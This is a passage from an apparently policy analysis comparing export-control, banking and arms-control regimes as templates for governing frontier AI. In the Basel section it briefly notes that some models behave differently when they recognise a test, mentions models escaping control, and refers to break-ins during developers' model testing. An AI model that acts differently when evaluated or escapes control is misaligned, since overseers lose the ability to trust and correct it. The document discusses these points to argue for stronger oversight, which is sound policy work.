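EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that Russia has vetoed new dual-use listings since 2022. But in December 2025 the members, including Russia, still agreed to update the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and to drop some temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They have not agreed on more strategic technologies, including quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips.

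The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can't remove Russia, because there is no procedure for expelling a member and any decision to do so would need Russia's vote. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that adding an item to the control lists can take up to three years. Several leading AI models have been released and superseded in less time.

Like-minded members have instead adopted the blocked controls individually, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". During 2024 France, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway introduced national controls on emerging technologies such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. The meetings in Vienna still helped. According to a June 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, members had discussed these technologies within Wassenaar before putting them into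 their own laws.

The EU had to find a legal basis to follow. It is not itself a member of Wassenaar, though individual EU countries are, and the European Commission can generally add items to the EU's control list only to reflect what the regimes have agreed. In September 2025 the Commission nevertheless added items that Russia had kept off Wassenaar's lists, including quantum technology and advanced computing circuits. It treated them as commitments that EU countries had already accepted as Wassenaar members, according to Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026). Britain introduced similar entries that December.

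Separate national lists leave gaps. Goods move freely inside the EU, so a company could send an item from a country that controls it to one that doesn't and export it from there. The Commission has warned of this "forum shopping", according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The 2025 update closes the gap for the items it covers, but more than half of EU countries also have their own controls.

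### An equivalence decision in security law

The American version of Wassenaar minus one uses export licensing as a trade tool. On 6 September 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export 24 categories of quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing technology to anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) also created an exception for exports to countries that control the same items in an equivalent way, so whether an American company needs a licence to sell a listed quantum computer abroad depends on the destination.

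| Destination | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|
| A country with equivalent controls on that item | No individual licence |
| Another close partner | A licence, which Commerce expects to approve |
| China or Russia | A licence, which Commerce expects to refuse |
| Most other countries | A licence, which Commerce decides case by case |

The US government is judging whether other countries' rules are equivalent to its own, as a regulator does with foreign kettle rules, but its purpose is different. The kettle regulator wants to protect people at home, while the Commerce Department wants to be sure that a quantum computer sent to Japan won't then go to China.

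Commerce judges each item separately, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for chipmaking tools. By late 2024, CSIS counted 11 eligible countries: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. Eligibility saves exporters time and paperwork, but the benefit is fairly small because Commerce would probably have approved most sales to close partners anyway. The test compares the technical limits in the two countries' rules, and a match doesn't show that customs officers enforce them.

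A similar exception for frontier AI models or chips would be attractive because its published conditions would let allies see what they have to do. "Trusted partner" status had no published conditions in June 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of both advanced chips and model weights. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusals. Every other country faced a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, unless the buyers passed extra security checks. A country in this last group could double its limit by aligning its export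 controls and technology security with those of the United States.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with an exemption for companies in the 18 partner countries. It did not cover published weights. It also excluded any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, since a licence would achieve little if foreigners could already download something better.

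This ranking was much cruder than the September 2024 exception. It put ten EU countries in the top group and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle, even though they share a single market and a common export control law. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

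The rule never operated, so there is no evidence of whether it would have made anyone safer. Its early end suggests that ranking countries is politically damaging, and that when one administration creates a system alone, the next can end it.

### Chips, weights and rented computers

An export regime suits frontier AI in some respects. It lets a small group of governments share sensitive information in confidence, which a worldwide body would find difficult. The supply chain for advanced chips also passes through a few companies, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print them. Some rough arithmetic shows why inspectors could keep track of chips by counting them. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. It is hard to hide that many chips and the electricity to run them. The finished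 model is another matter. At one byte per number, the weights of a model with two trillion of them fill two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. (By the same arithmetic, a country at its limit under the AI Diffusion Rule could still have trained a model big enough for the rule to cover.)

Even physical goods can get past export controls that many states share. According to the European Commission, the 39 members of a coalition against Russia's war have adopted substantially similar export controls on Russia. Yet after one overnight attack in October 2025, President Zelensky said that the Russian weapons contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, from companies in the United States, Germany, Japan and elsewhere. According to WorldECR's summary of a European Parliament briefing, such parts pass through intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye, which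 is itself a Wassenaar member.

Supporters of chip controls can fairly reply that a drone needs a handful of ordinary chips and a frontier model needs tens of thousands of the best ones, so smuggling that keeps a drone factory running may be far too small to train a frontier model. They can also argue that controls are useful even if they only delay a rival. The evidence on delay is mixed. The two open Chinese models that Britain tested were only months behind closed ones at hacking, though the gap might have been smaller still without the controls. The US government has had doubts too. Reiners writes that it relaxed its limits on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025, reasoning that the limits would hand the market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

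Remote access is harder to control. A company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them over the internet in a third country, and a customer can use a model without ever receiving its weights. Export regimes cover transfers, and American lawyers were still arguing in June 2026 about whether remote use counts as a transfer. Members could agree to make data centres identify large customers, but they would then be regulating a domestic service as well as exports.

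### Limits on outsiders, not on members

The larger problem is that these regimes don't restrain the domestic developers whose work creates many of the risks. Wassenaar members accept no limit on what they build for themselves. An AI version could keep weights and chips away from terrorists or hostile states while leaving American, British and French laboratories free to train any model they wanted. All the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 began inside American companies testing their own models, and none involved an export.

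A group of suppliers could fix part of this by changing its membership terms so that only countries that license their own frontier laboratories get easy access to chips. This would make the export exception more like a reciprocal obligation. That might work on a country that buys its chips from America. It would not bind the United States, which would be granting the exception, unless other members were prepared to withhold something in return. The Netherlands could in theory withhold ASML's machines, but it has shown no sign of wanting to.

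China's absence from Wassenaar also matters, because it has leading AI developers and is building its own chip industry. SIPRI suggests reviewing China's old applications to join Wassenaar and two other regimes, which stalled over members' concerns about its record on proliferation. China's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that rivals can belong to the same regime. But because Wassenaar works by consensus, joining would give China the same veto that Russia has used, and American chip controls aim partly to keep China behind.

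SIPRI distinguishes the regimes' lists, which traditionally apply to every destination and rest on shared security aims, from controls aimed at one country, which invite retaliation. China has already responded to American chip controls with its own controls on critical minerals. Beijing might therefore be interested in a regime to keep dangerous model weights away from terrorists and thieves, but would have no interest in one meant to preserve an American lead.

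### Pax Silica and the allies' limits

Even close allies resist copying American controls. Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, was due to reach 24 members in June 2026, but its declaration is not legally binding, according to Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. The EU joined late that month, after France dropped its objections. Reiners reports that the EU had first received informal guarantees that it would not have to mirror American chip export controls, such as those on ASML's equipment.

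The Dutch had reason to be careful. Although they had worked with Washington on limiting ASML's sales of its most advanced machines to China, the United States extended the restrictions to two older generations of machines in October 2023 without their agreement. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. On 30 November 2026 Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

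Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that Šefčovič also insisted there was "no leakage" from Europe. He presumably meant chipmaking equipment, since European components keep turning up in Russian weapons. Europe's objection is partly about who decides, because the EU had already listed many of the technologies that Washington controls. It is also about money, because ASML and its German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, would lose sales under the bill. Under an AI export regime, some members would likewise have to give up far more business than others.

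## The Basel Committee: common rules for banks whose failure crosses borders

Unlike the members of Wassenaar, the bank regulators on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agree on limits for their own countries' firms. No treaty requires anyone to follow the committee's standards, but virtually every country with international banks adopted the committee's first capital rule.

This record has made banking a popular model for governing frontier AI, between trade tools and arms control. A failing bank can bring down banks in other countries. Supervisors read banks' confidential records and share some of what they learn with colleagues abroad. Banks also profit from taking less care, as AI developers can, so the common rules have to work even when they go against the interests of the firms they cover.

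### Home and host supervisors

On 26 June 1974, West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank in Cologne, at the end of the German working day. Other banks had paid it Deutschmarks that day but did not receive the dollars they were due in New York. Lending between banks in New York stopped and several institutions nearly collapsed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*.

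The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up the committee at the end of that year. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and has expanded its membership to 45 institutions in 28 jurisdictions, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*.

The committee first had to decide which national authorities would supervise which banks. Its 1975 agreement, the Concordat, followed the principles that no foreign bank should escape supervision and that supervision should be adequate. Under the 1983 version, as the Swiss Federal Banking Commission describes it, the authority in a banking group's home country supervises the whole group, and host authorities supervise the parts on their own territory. If a Canadian bank owns a subsidiary in London, Canadian authorities supervise the whole group and British authorities supervise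 the subsidiary.

For AI, the same division would make the United States responsible for Anthropic as a whole and Germany responsible for what Anthropic offers there. In April 2026 Germany's BSI had no American counterpart with a recognised duty to supervise, and this division would give it one. But bank supervisors also have a local safeguard. Britain's can require a Canadian bank's British subsidiary to keep its own capital in Britain, in case the Canadian supervisor misses a problem. With AI, a country cannot keep a similar reserve to protect itself against a model that someone trains badly elsewhere.

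The committee's standards have no legal force. Members promise to implement them fully for their internationally active banks, and each government then writes its own law. Since 2012, supervisors from other member countries have compared these laws with the standards and published the differences. The reviews resemble the audits of national aviation regulators, but they mostly examine the rules rather than how well supervisors enforce them.

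The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers the whole financial system. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions with standard-setting bodies, including the Basel Committee, and its chair reports to the G20. Like the Basel Committee, it cannot give orders to a bank.

### The 8% rule

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it doesn't have to pay back, mainly shareholders' money and past profits. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses before depositors lose anything. Shareholders usually want less of it, because in good years they then earn the same profit on a smaller investment.

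Under the Basel Accord of 1988, banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. An ordinary loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value, and a loan to a rich country's government at zero.

Suppose a bank has lent €100 million of each kind. Its weighted assets are 100 × 1 + 100 × 0.5 + 100 × 0, or €150 million, so it must hold 8% of that, or €12 million, in capital. With that minimum, it can lose up to 4% of the €300 million it has lent before its capital runs out.

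These weights were crude. They did not distinguish sound companies from struggling ones, or one rich government from another. (In 2012 private holders of Greek government bonds, which European banks had carried at zero weight, lost more than half the face value.) The committee therefore let banks use their own risk models if their supervisors approved, for trading from 1996 and for loans under Basel II, the 2004 revision.

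Suppose our bank's model gives the company loans a weight of 60% and the mortgages 15%. Weighted assets fall to €75 million and required capital to €6 million. The loans are the same, but now a loss of 2% would use up the capital. The model may be right, since the bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does. But the bank also has a reason to choose whichever reasonable assumptions give the lowest capital requirement.

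In 2017 the committee completed two fixes to its capital rules. An output floor stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets, as calculated by its own models, from falling below 72.5% of the total under standard weights. A leverage ratio requires banks to hold capital equal to at least 3% of all their assets, whatever the risk.

| Method | Assets counted (€ million) | Required capital (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
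| 1988 weights | 150 | 12 |
| The bank's own model | 75 | 6 |
| The bank's own model, with the output floor | 108.75 | 8.7 |
| Leverage ratio | 300 | 9 |

The table simplifies a little, because the real floor uses newer standard weights and the leverage ratio counts only the better kinds of capital.

An AI developer that assesses its own model under the EU's AI Act is in much the same position as the bank in the second row, but regulators have no standard figure to use as a floor. The developer chooses many of the tests and how to count the results, and the counting method can change a score greatly.

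Supervisors can also detect a bad trading model. The model predicts a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three days in a trading year of 250. If losses exceed the prediction on five or more days, supervisors can raise the bank's capital requirement, and if they exceed it on ten or more, supervisors presume the model is wrong. There is no such test for an AI developer's estimate that its model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe.

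### Why Japan joined

The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s convinced American politicians that their banks had too little capital. American bankers replied that if they alone had to hold more, Japanese competitors with less capital would undercut them. Talks in Basel were slow, and in January 1987 American and British regulators announced that they had agreed on a capital standard between themselves.

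The announcement worried the Japanese because every international bank needed to be in New York and London. If the two governments applied the standard to foreign banks that wanted to open or expand there, Japan's fast-growing banks could be shut out. Japan negotiated, and by December the committee had a proposal that all its members could support. In return, Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which left them exposed when Japanese share prices collapsed a few years later.

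This is probably the best example of market-access leverage producing a common safety rule, but it depended on two conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet. First, the countries threatening exclusion controlled markets that the holdout's banks needed, whereas China's AI developers have a large market at home. Second, the United States wanted other countries to adopt the rule because it was already tightening requirements on its own banks. American AI companies face no binding federal safety standard, so they have no compliance costs that they would want foreign rivals to share. If Congress passed one of the bills now before it, these companies might become the strongest advocates of an international standard.

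### BCCI and the crisis of 2008

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how a bank could exploit gaps between home and host supervision. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. No authority properly supervised the whole bank. Regulators from several countries eventually formed a group to share information, but BCCI kept operating until July 1991, when regulators closed it after auditors reported enormous fraud.

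The following year the committee turned some of the Concordat's principles into minimum standards. A capable home authority must supervise every international banking group as a whole, and a host authority that doubts this can restrict the bank or refuse it entry. AI companies could exploit the same gap, for example by incorporating in one country, employing researchers in a second and training models in a third. A similar rule requiring every developer to have one capable home regulator would be worth adopting early.

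Letting banks assess their own risks was a more expensive failure. In June 2007 Britain's regulator approved the risk models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, which then concluded that it had capital to spare and announced a dividend increase of about 30%. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock failed because it could no longer borrow, which capital rules did not address, but it had been preparing to pay out capital that it was about to need.

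By the peak of the crisis, according to BIS, many people no longer believed banks' reported capital ratios, and the committee's own analysis found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated them. The committee's main response, Basel III, required more and better capital, enough cash to survive 30 days of stress, and an extra capital buffer that regulators can raise during credit booms.

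The crisis also exposed a problem with recognition. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, had taken deposits from about 300,000 people in Britain through a branch that European rules left largely to Iceland's supervisors. When the bank collapsed in October 2008, Iceland could not cover the deposits. Britain paid its savers and froze the bank's assets under an anti-terrorism law. A home supervisor can be honest but too small for the firm it supervises, and a country that attracts a frontier laboratory with cheap electricity could easily end up in that position.

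### Peer review without penalties

In December 2014 the committee's reviewers rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Among other things, the EU had exempted many derivatives contracts with ordinary companies from a capital charge, and it kept the exemption after the review. Peer review did work on smaller matters, since many countries corrected their rules during the reviews.

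The standards now face a harder test in the United States, where the Federal Reserve proposed its version of the last Basel III reforms in March 2026. In a dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Federal Reserve board member Barr (2026) counts more than 20 material departures that weaken the standard. For trading risks, the proposal drops the output floor and instead uses the standard calculation as a cap, so a bank whose own model gives a higher requirement would only have to meet the standard one. Barr fears a "race to the bottom". Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month, as Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman*.

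Europe had already begun to respond. On the day of the American proposal, European regulators faced growing calls to do the same, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on New Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026). The EU had postponed its trading rules for two years, the longest delay its law allows. In June the European Commission adopted a temporary multiplier to protect EU banks from unequal competition, citing the American departures in particular. The rules will start in January 2027, but AFME (2026), a European association of banks and other financial firms, says the multiplier will cancel any rise in capital requirements they cause until the end of 2029. Britain plans to start in 2027 but delay the rules on banks' own models until 2028.

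Basel III, agreed after the worst financial crisis in decades, is still not fully in force. An AI standard that took as long would apply to models that had been out of use for years. Most of Basel III has taken effect, though, and banks in member countries hold far more capital than they did in 2007. The Committee is good at raising minimum standards for all its members after a disaster, but much worse at maintaining them once its largest member wants to relax them.

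### A Basel Committee for AI

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "geotechnology stability board", modelled on the FSB, to watch for dangers from AI and coordinate responses. The 2026 proposals borrow more of the mechanisms of international financial regulation.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, starts from what regulators learned in 2008, that each bank can look safe on its own while all of them depend on the same thing. Mehta proposes that laboratories report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator, which would look for patterns across companies and pass each report to a team with a response already prepared. Other countries would have their own coordinators and use the same reporting format. The plan covers models that developers use internally, where current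 law is weakest.

The 2026 break-ins are a good argument for this part. A coordinator that heard about Gemini's break-ins in May could have warned the other developers that used the same outside firm's tests, about two months before the firm warned them.

The second part of the plan is closer to the 8% rule. Mehta would score every model and require stronger precautions, such as tighter isolation or more outside audits, for models with worse scores. His main measure multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it reaches. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, with factors of 0.9 for independence and 0.5 for reach, scores 9 × 10²⁵. If the developer successfully argues that the reach factor should be 0.1, the score falls to 1.8 × 10²⁵ without any change to the model.

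Mehta calls such gaming the most important structural weakness, and proposes audits, standard tables for the factors, and publication of both the developer's score and the standard one. Another problem is that both factors are relative to the leading model, which Mehta likes because the scale then moves with the frontier. If a rival releases a model that acts twice as independently, the old leader's score halves even though that model is as dangerous as before.

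His other two measures are how many hours experts spend attacking the model and how consistently it behaves safely. The first counts hours for less when testers lack independence or access, so 500 hours by outsiders who can only send the model questions count as much as 100 hours by equally independent experts who have its weights.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) focus more on authority than on scores. They welcome the evaluators Anthropic has invited in, but point out that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay, can move from a question to an order through known steps, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. They propose supervisors in each laboratory, paid from a pooled fund, who could stop a large training run, a release, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment.

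The arrangement could begin as a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined each other through their clearing house and could expel a member that failed. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments. AI laboratories have no comparable need for their competitors, so a contract would need some other penalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only a law would make the system last. They also cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. Its Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had been concerned for years, but didn't use its strongest measure before the collapse.

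A third version would be American. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a government regulator. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers the basic form reasonable but compares industry funding to the credit ratings that banks paid for before 2008. It also doubts that allies would accept an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of international standards. The objection is fair, but the Basel rules began as an arrangement between two countries. Allies could respond to an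 American body by creating their own, and the two could then negotiate a common standard.

### No unit for safety

Capital requirements work partly because accountants can measure capital. Supervisors argue about the risk weights, but they agree on the unit of measurement and can trace money through a bank's books. Mehta concedes that AI has no such accounts to audit. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas a loan's risk doesn't change when an auditor examines it.

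Investors provide a second check on banks by selling shares in those they distrust. If everything else fails, a central bank can lend to stop a panic. Mehta writes that nobody can do the equivalent for a model that has escaped control, so the precautions have to work the first time. He expects the most serious objection to be that ratios and tiers would make AI regulation look rigorous and give false assurance. He replies that his measures should be tested in trials first.

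They could be useful on those terms, especially for comparing one laboratory with another. Regulators could also do without a single score for now. The leverage ratio ignores most of what matters, but it is valuable because banks find it hard to argue down. Regulators could use training compute in the same way for AI, requiring an outside inspection of any model above a compute threshold, however safe its developer thinks it is. Inspectors could then check simple facts, such as whether the test environment had an internet connection.

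### Rivals in the same club

China joined the Basel Committee in 2009 and also belongs to the Financial Stability Board. In 2013, the committee's reviewers rated China's capital rules compliant, a better grade than the EU got. Geopolitical rivalry therefore doesn't rule out common safety rules, or even countries reviewing one another's laws.

This is easier in banking for two reasons. First, Chinese banks want branches in New York and London, and foreign supervisors treat banks more favourably when their home rules meet the standard. Second, a well-capitalised Chinese bank does not threaten American security, so neither government minds if the other's banks become safer. A country that cheats gains at most a period of cheaper lending, not a lasting lead over a rival. In AI, each side would suspect the other of using the rules to slow it down.

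Central bankers had also spent decades meeting in Basel before they agreed on the 1988 rule, and most of them had some independence from their governments. The officials who test AI models work for ministries, security services and standards agencies, and China is not in their testing network. Even central bankers' cooperation has limits, as when the BIS suspended the Russian central bank from its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

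Supervisors would also find it harder to share information about frontier AI than about banks. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset, but an AI evaluator would soon produce some. A bank's loan book is confidential for commercial reasons, and a foreign supervisor who reads it learns nothing that would help in an attack on infrastructure.

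### What financial authorities can reach

Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August 2026. He warned that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system, partly because so many firms rely on the same few technology providers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He added that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

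Financial authorities can enforce only one of Bailey's two requests, that financial firms make sure they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack. Supervisors can make a bank prove that it could restore its accounts after losing its main data centre, and fine it if it can't. In the EU, they can also examine the cloud companies that banks depend on most, including businesses owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but only for the services those companies provide to the financial sector.

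He also asked for governments to support the safe release of AI models as a priority. The FSB can do little about this because it has no authority over AI laboratories. FSB (2026) says only that the FSB is looking at steps "within its mandate and expertise". If a laboratory in California trained a model that could break into payment systems, Bailey could tell British banks to prepare, but he would need the American government to stop the release.

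Financial authorities can still help in ways that don't require power over developers. They can report how much damage AI-aided attacks do to banks, which would give governments some of the shared evidence they lack. Finance ministers, who read the FSB's letters, also decide how much money the AI testing institutes get. Banks are large customers of AI companies, so a supervisor could require them to buy only models whose developers accept outside inspection. This would give developers a commercial reason to accept it, although attackers could still use a model against a bank that had refused to buy it.

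## Nuclear and biological treaties: limits with and without inspection

American and Soviet leaders in the 1980s had far more reason to distrust each other than bank supervisors do. Each side had missiles aimed at the other and could have gained by secretly keeping some it had promised to destroy. In 1987 they still agreed to give up a whole class of missiles, on terms that let each side watch the other destroy them.

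### Two treaties between rivals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, most of them Soviet, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Crews blew them up, burned their engine stages or cut them in half.

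New START, which took effect in 2011, capped long-range nuclear weapons instead of banning them. The text of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* give the main terms of the two treaties.

| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each side | No missiles of the banned type | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in total |
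| Data exchange | Every six months | Every six months |
| Example of a notification | Within 48 hours after moving a missile | 48 hours before certain new missiles leave the factory |
| Short-notice inspections | 20 a year at first, later 15, then 10 | Up to 18 a year |
| Body for disputes | Special Verification Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
| Notice of withdrawal | Six months | Three months |

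When American inspectors arrived at a Russian missile base under New START, Russian officers had to tell them how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads themselves. The Russians could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. This let the inspectors check compliance with the limit without learning how Russia built its weapons.

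Because bombers' weapons were hard to count, the negotiators also treated each bomber as carrying one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. Both sides normally keep bombs in storage, so inspectors would have found empty aircraft.

The INF Treaty was easier to check in one respect. It was a ban, so finding a single missile was enough to prove a violation, whereas inspectors enforcing a cap would have had to count all the others too. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. The Americans watched the gates at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets watched a plant in Magna, Utah.

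### What 18 inspections can find

Inspectors can deter cheating without visiting every site. Suppose a country has declared 100 sites, five of them violate the treaty, and inspectors choose 18 at random. The violations stay hidden only if all five are among the 82 sites that the inspectors skip. The first has an 82 in 100 chance of being skipped, the second then has 81 in 99, and so on:

82/100 × 81/99 × 80/98 × 79/97 × 78/96 ≈ 36%

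The inspectors therefore have about a 64% chance of finding at least one violation. That chance rises quickly if they draw a new sample each year.

| Where the violations are | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of the 100 declared sites | 64% | 95% |
| 1 of the 100 declared sites | 18% | 45% |
| 5 secret sites that are not on the list | 0% | 0% |

A government considering whether to cheat has to weigh a 36% chance of getting away with it against the consequences of exposure, which might include a rival that starts building missiles again. At these odds, cheating for a year is worthwhile on average only if the gain from success is more than about 1.8 times the loss from getting caught.

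Sampling is much better at catching large violations than small ones. New START inspectors could count the warheads on only ten missiles a year. If Russia had secretly added a warhead to 100 of 500 missiles, ten random checks would have found at least one of them about 90% of the time. If it had added a warhead to one missile, the chance would have been 2%. This low chance was acceptable because one extra warhead makes almost no difference to a country facing 1,550.

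Sampling declared sites cannot detect violations at secret ones, since inspectors could visit all 100 declared sites and find nothing. Treaties therefore need other ways to make hiding difficult. The INF Treaty required every remaining missile to be at a listed location or on a journey that its owner would report, so a missile seen anywhere else was a violation. New START gave each missile a unique identifier. Both treaties barred the two sides from interfering with each other's surveillance satellites.

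### How both treaties ended

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence eventually said it thought Russia had developed the weapon by testing it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a mobile launcher.

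Russia denied this and made accusations of its own, including that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's dispute commission met in 2016 without progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. NATO allies did not jointly conclude that Russia had broken the treaty until December 2018. The United States withdrew the following August, having also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

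Inspections were the first part of New START to stop. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). But they had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying American travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from making equivalent visits. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

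Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The report did not find that this threatened American national security. Satellites and other intelligence could still reveal a large build-up, but without inspections they couldn't show whether Russia had 1,549 warheads or 1,560.

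In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Trump called it a good idea, but his government had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. American officials wanted a treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing stockpile (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage". On 19 November the three countries' presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no negotiations on limits had begun (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

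### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including Russia and the United States, can veto any action.

President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik,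 one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The convention's members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries at the talks supported the chairman's draft as a basis for agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. The United States then rejected the draft and said no changes could fix it.

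Ambassador Donald Mahley gave the American reasons in a statement reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). He said that visits could expose the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, as well as American biodefence research. He also argued that inspectors would not find much, because almost any biological facility of reasonable size could switch to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. Chemical weapons, by contrast, need ingredients that companies make in a limited number of recognisable plants, which governments can list and inspect regularly.

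The arithmetic supports him. If five of 10,000 laboratories are making weapons and inspectors visit 100 a year, they have about a 5% chance of reaching any of the five in a given year, and they might not recognise the weapons work if they did.

Supporters replied that the draft struck a reasonable balance between inspection and secrecy, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. They had a point, because rejecting weak inspections left the convention with none. The Soviet programme also included some very large plants, and a duty to declare them and open them to inspectors might have made them harder to explain. But the negotiators would not continue without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, and the convention still has no inspectors.

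### Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

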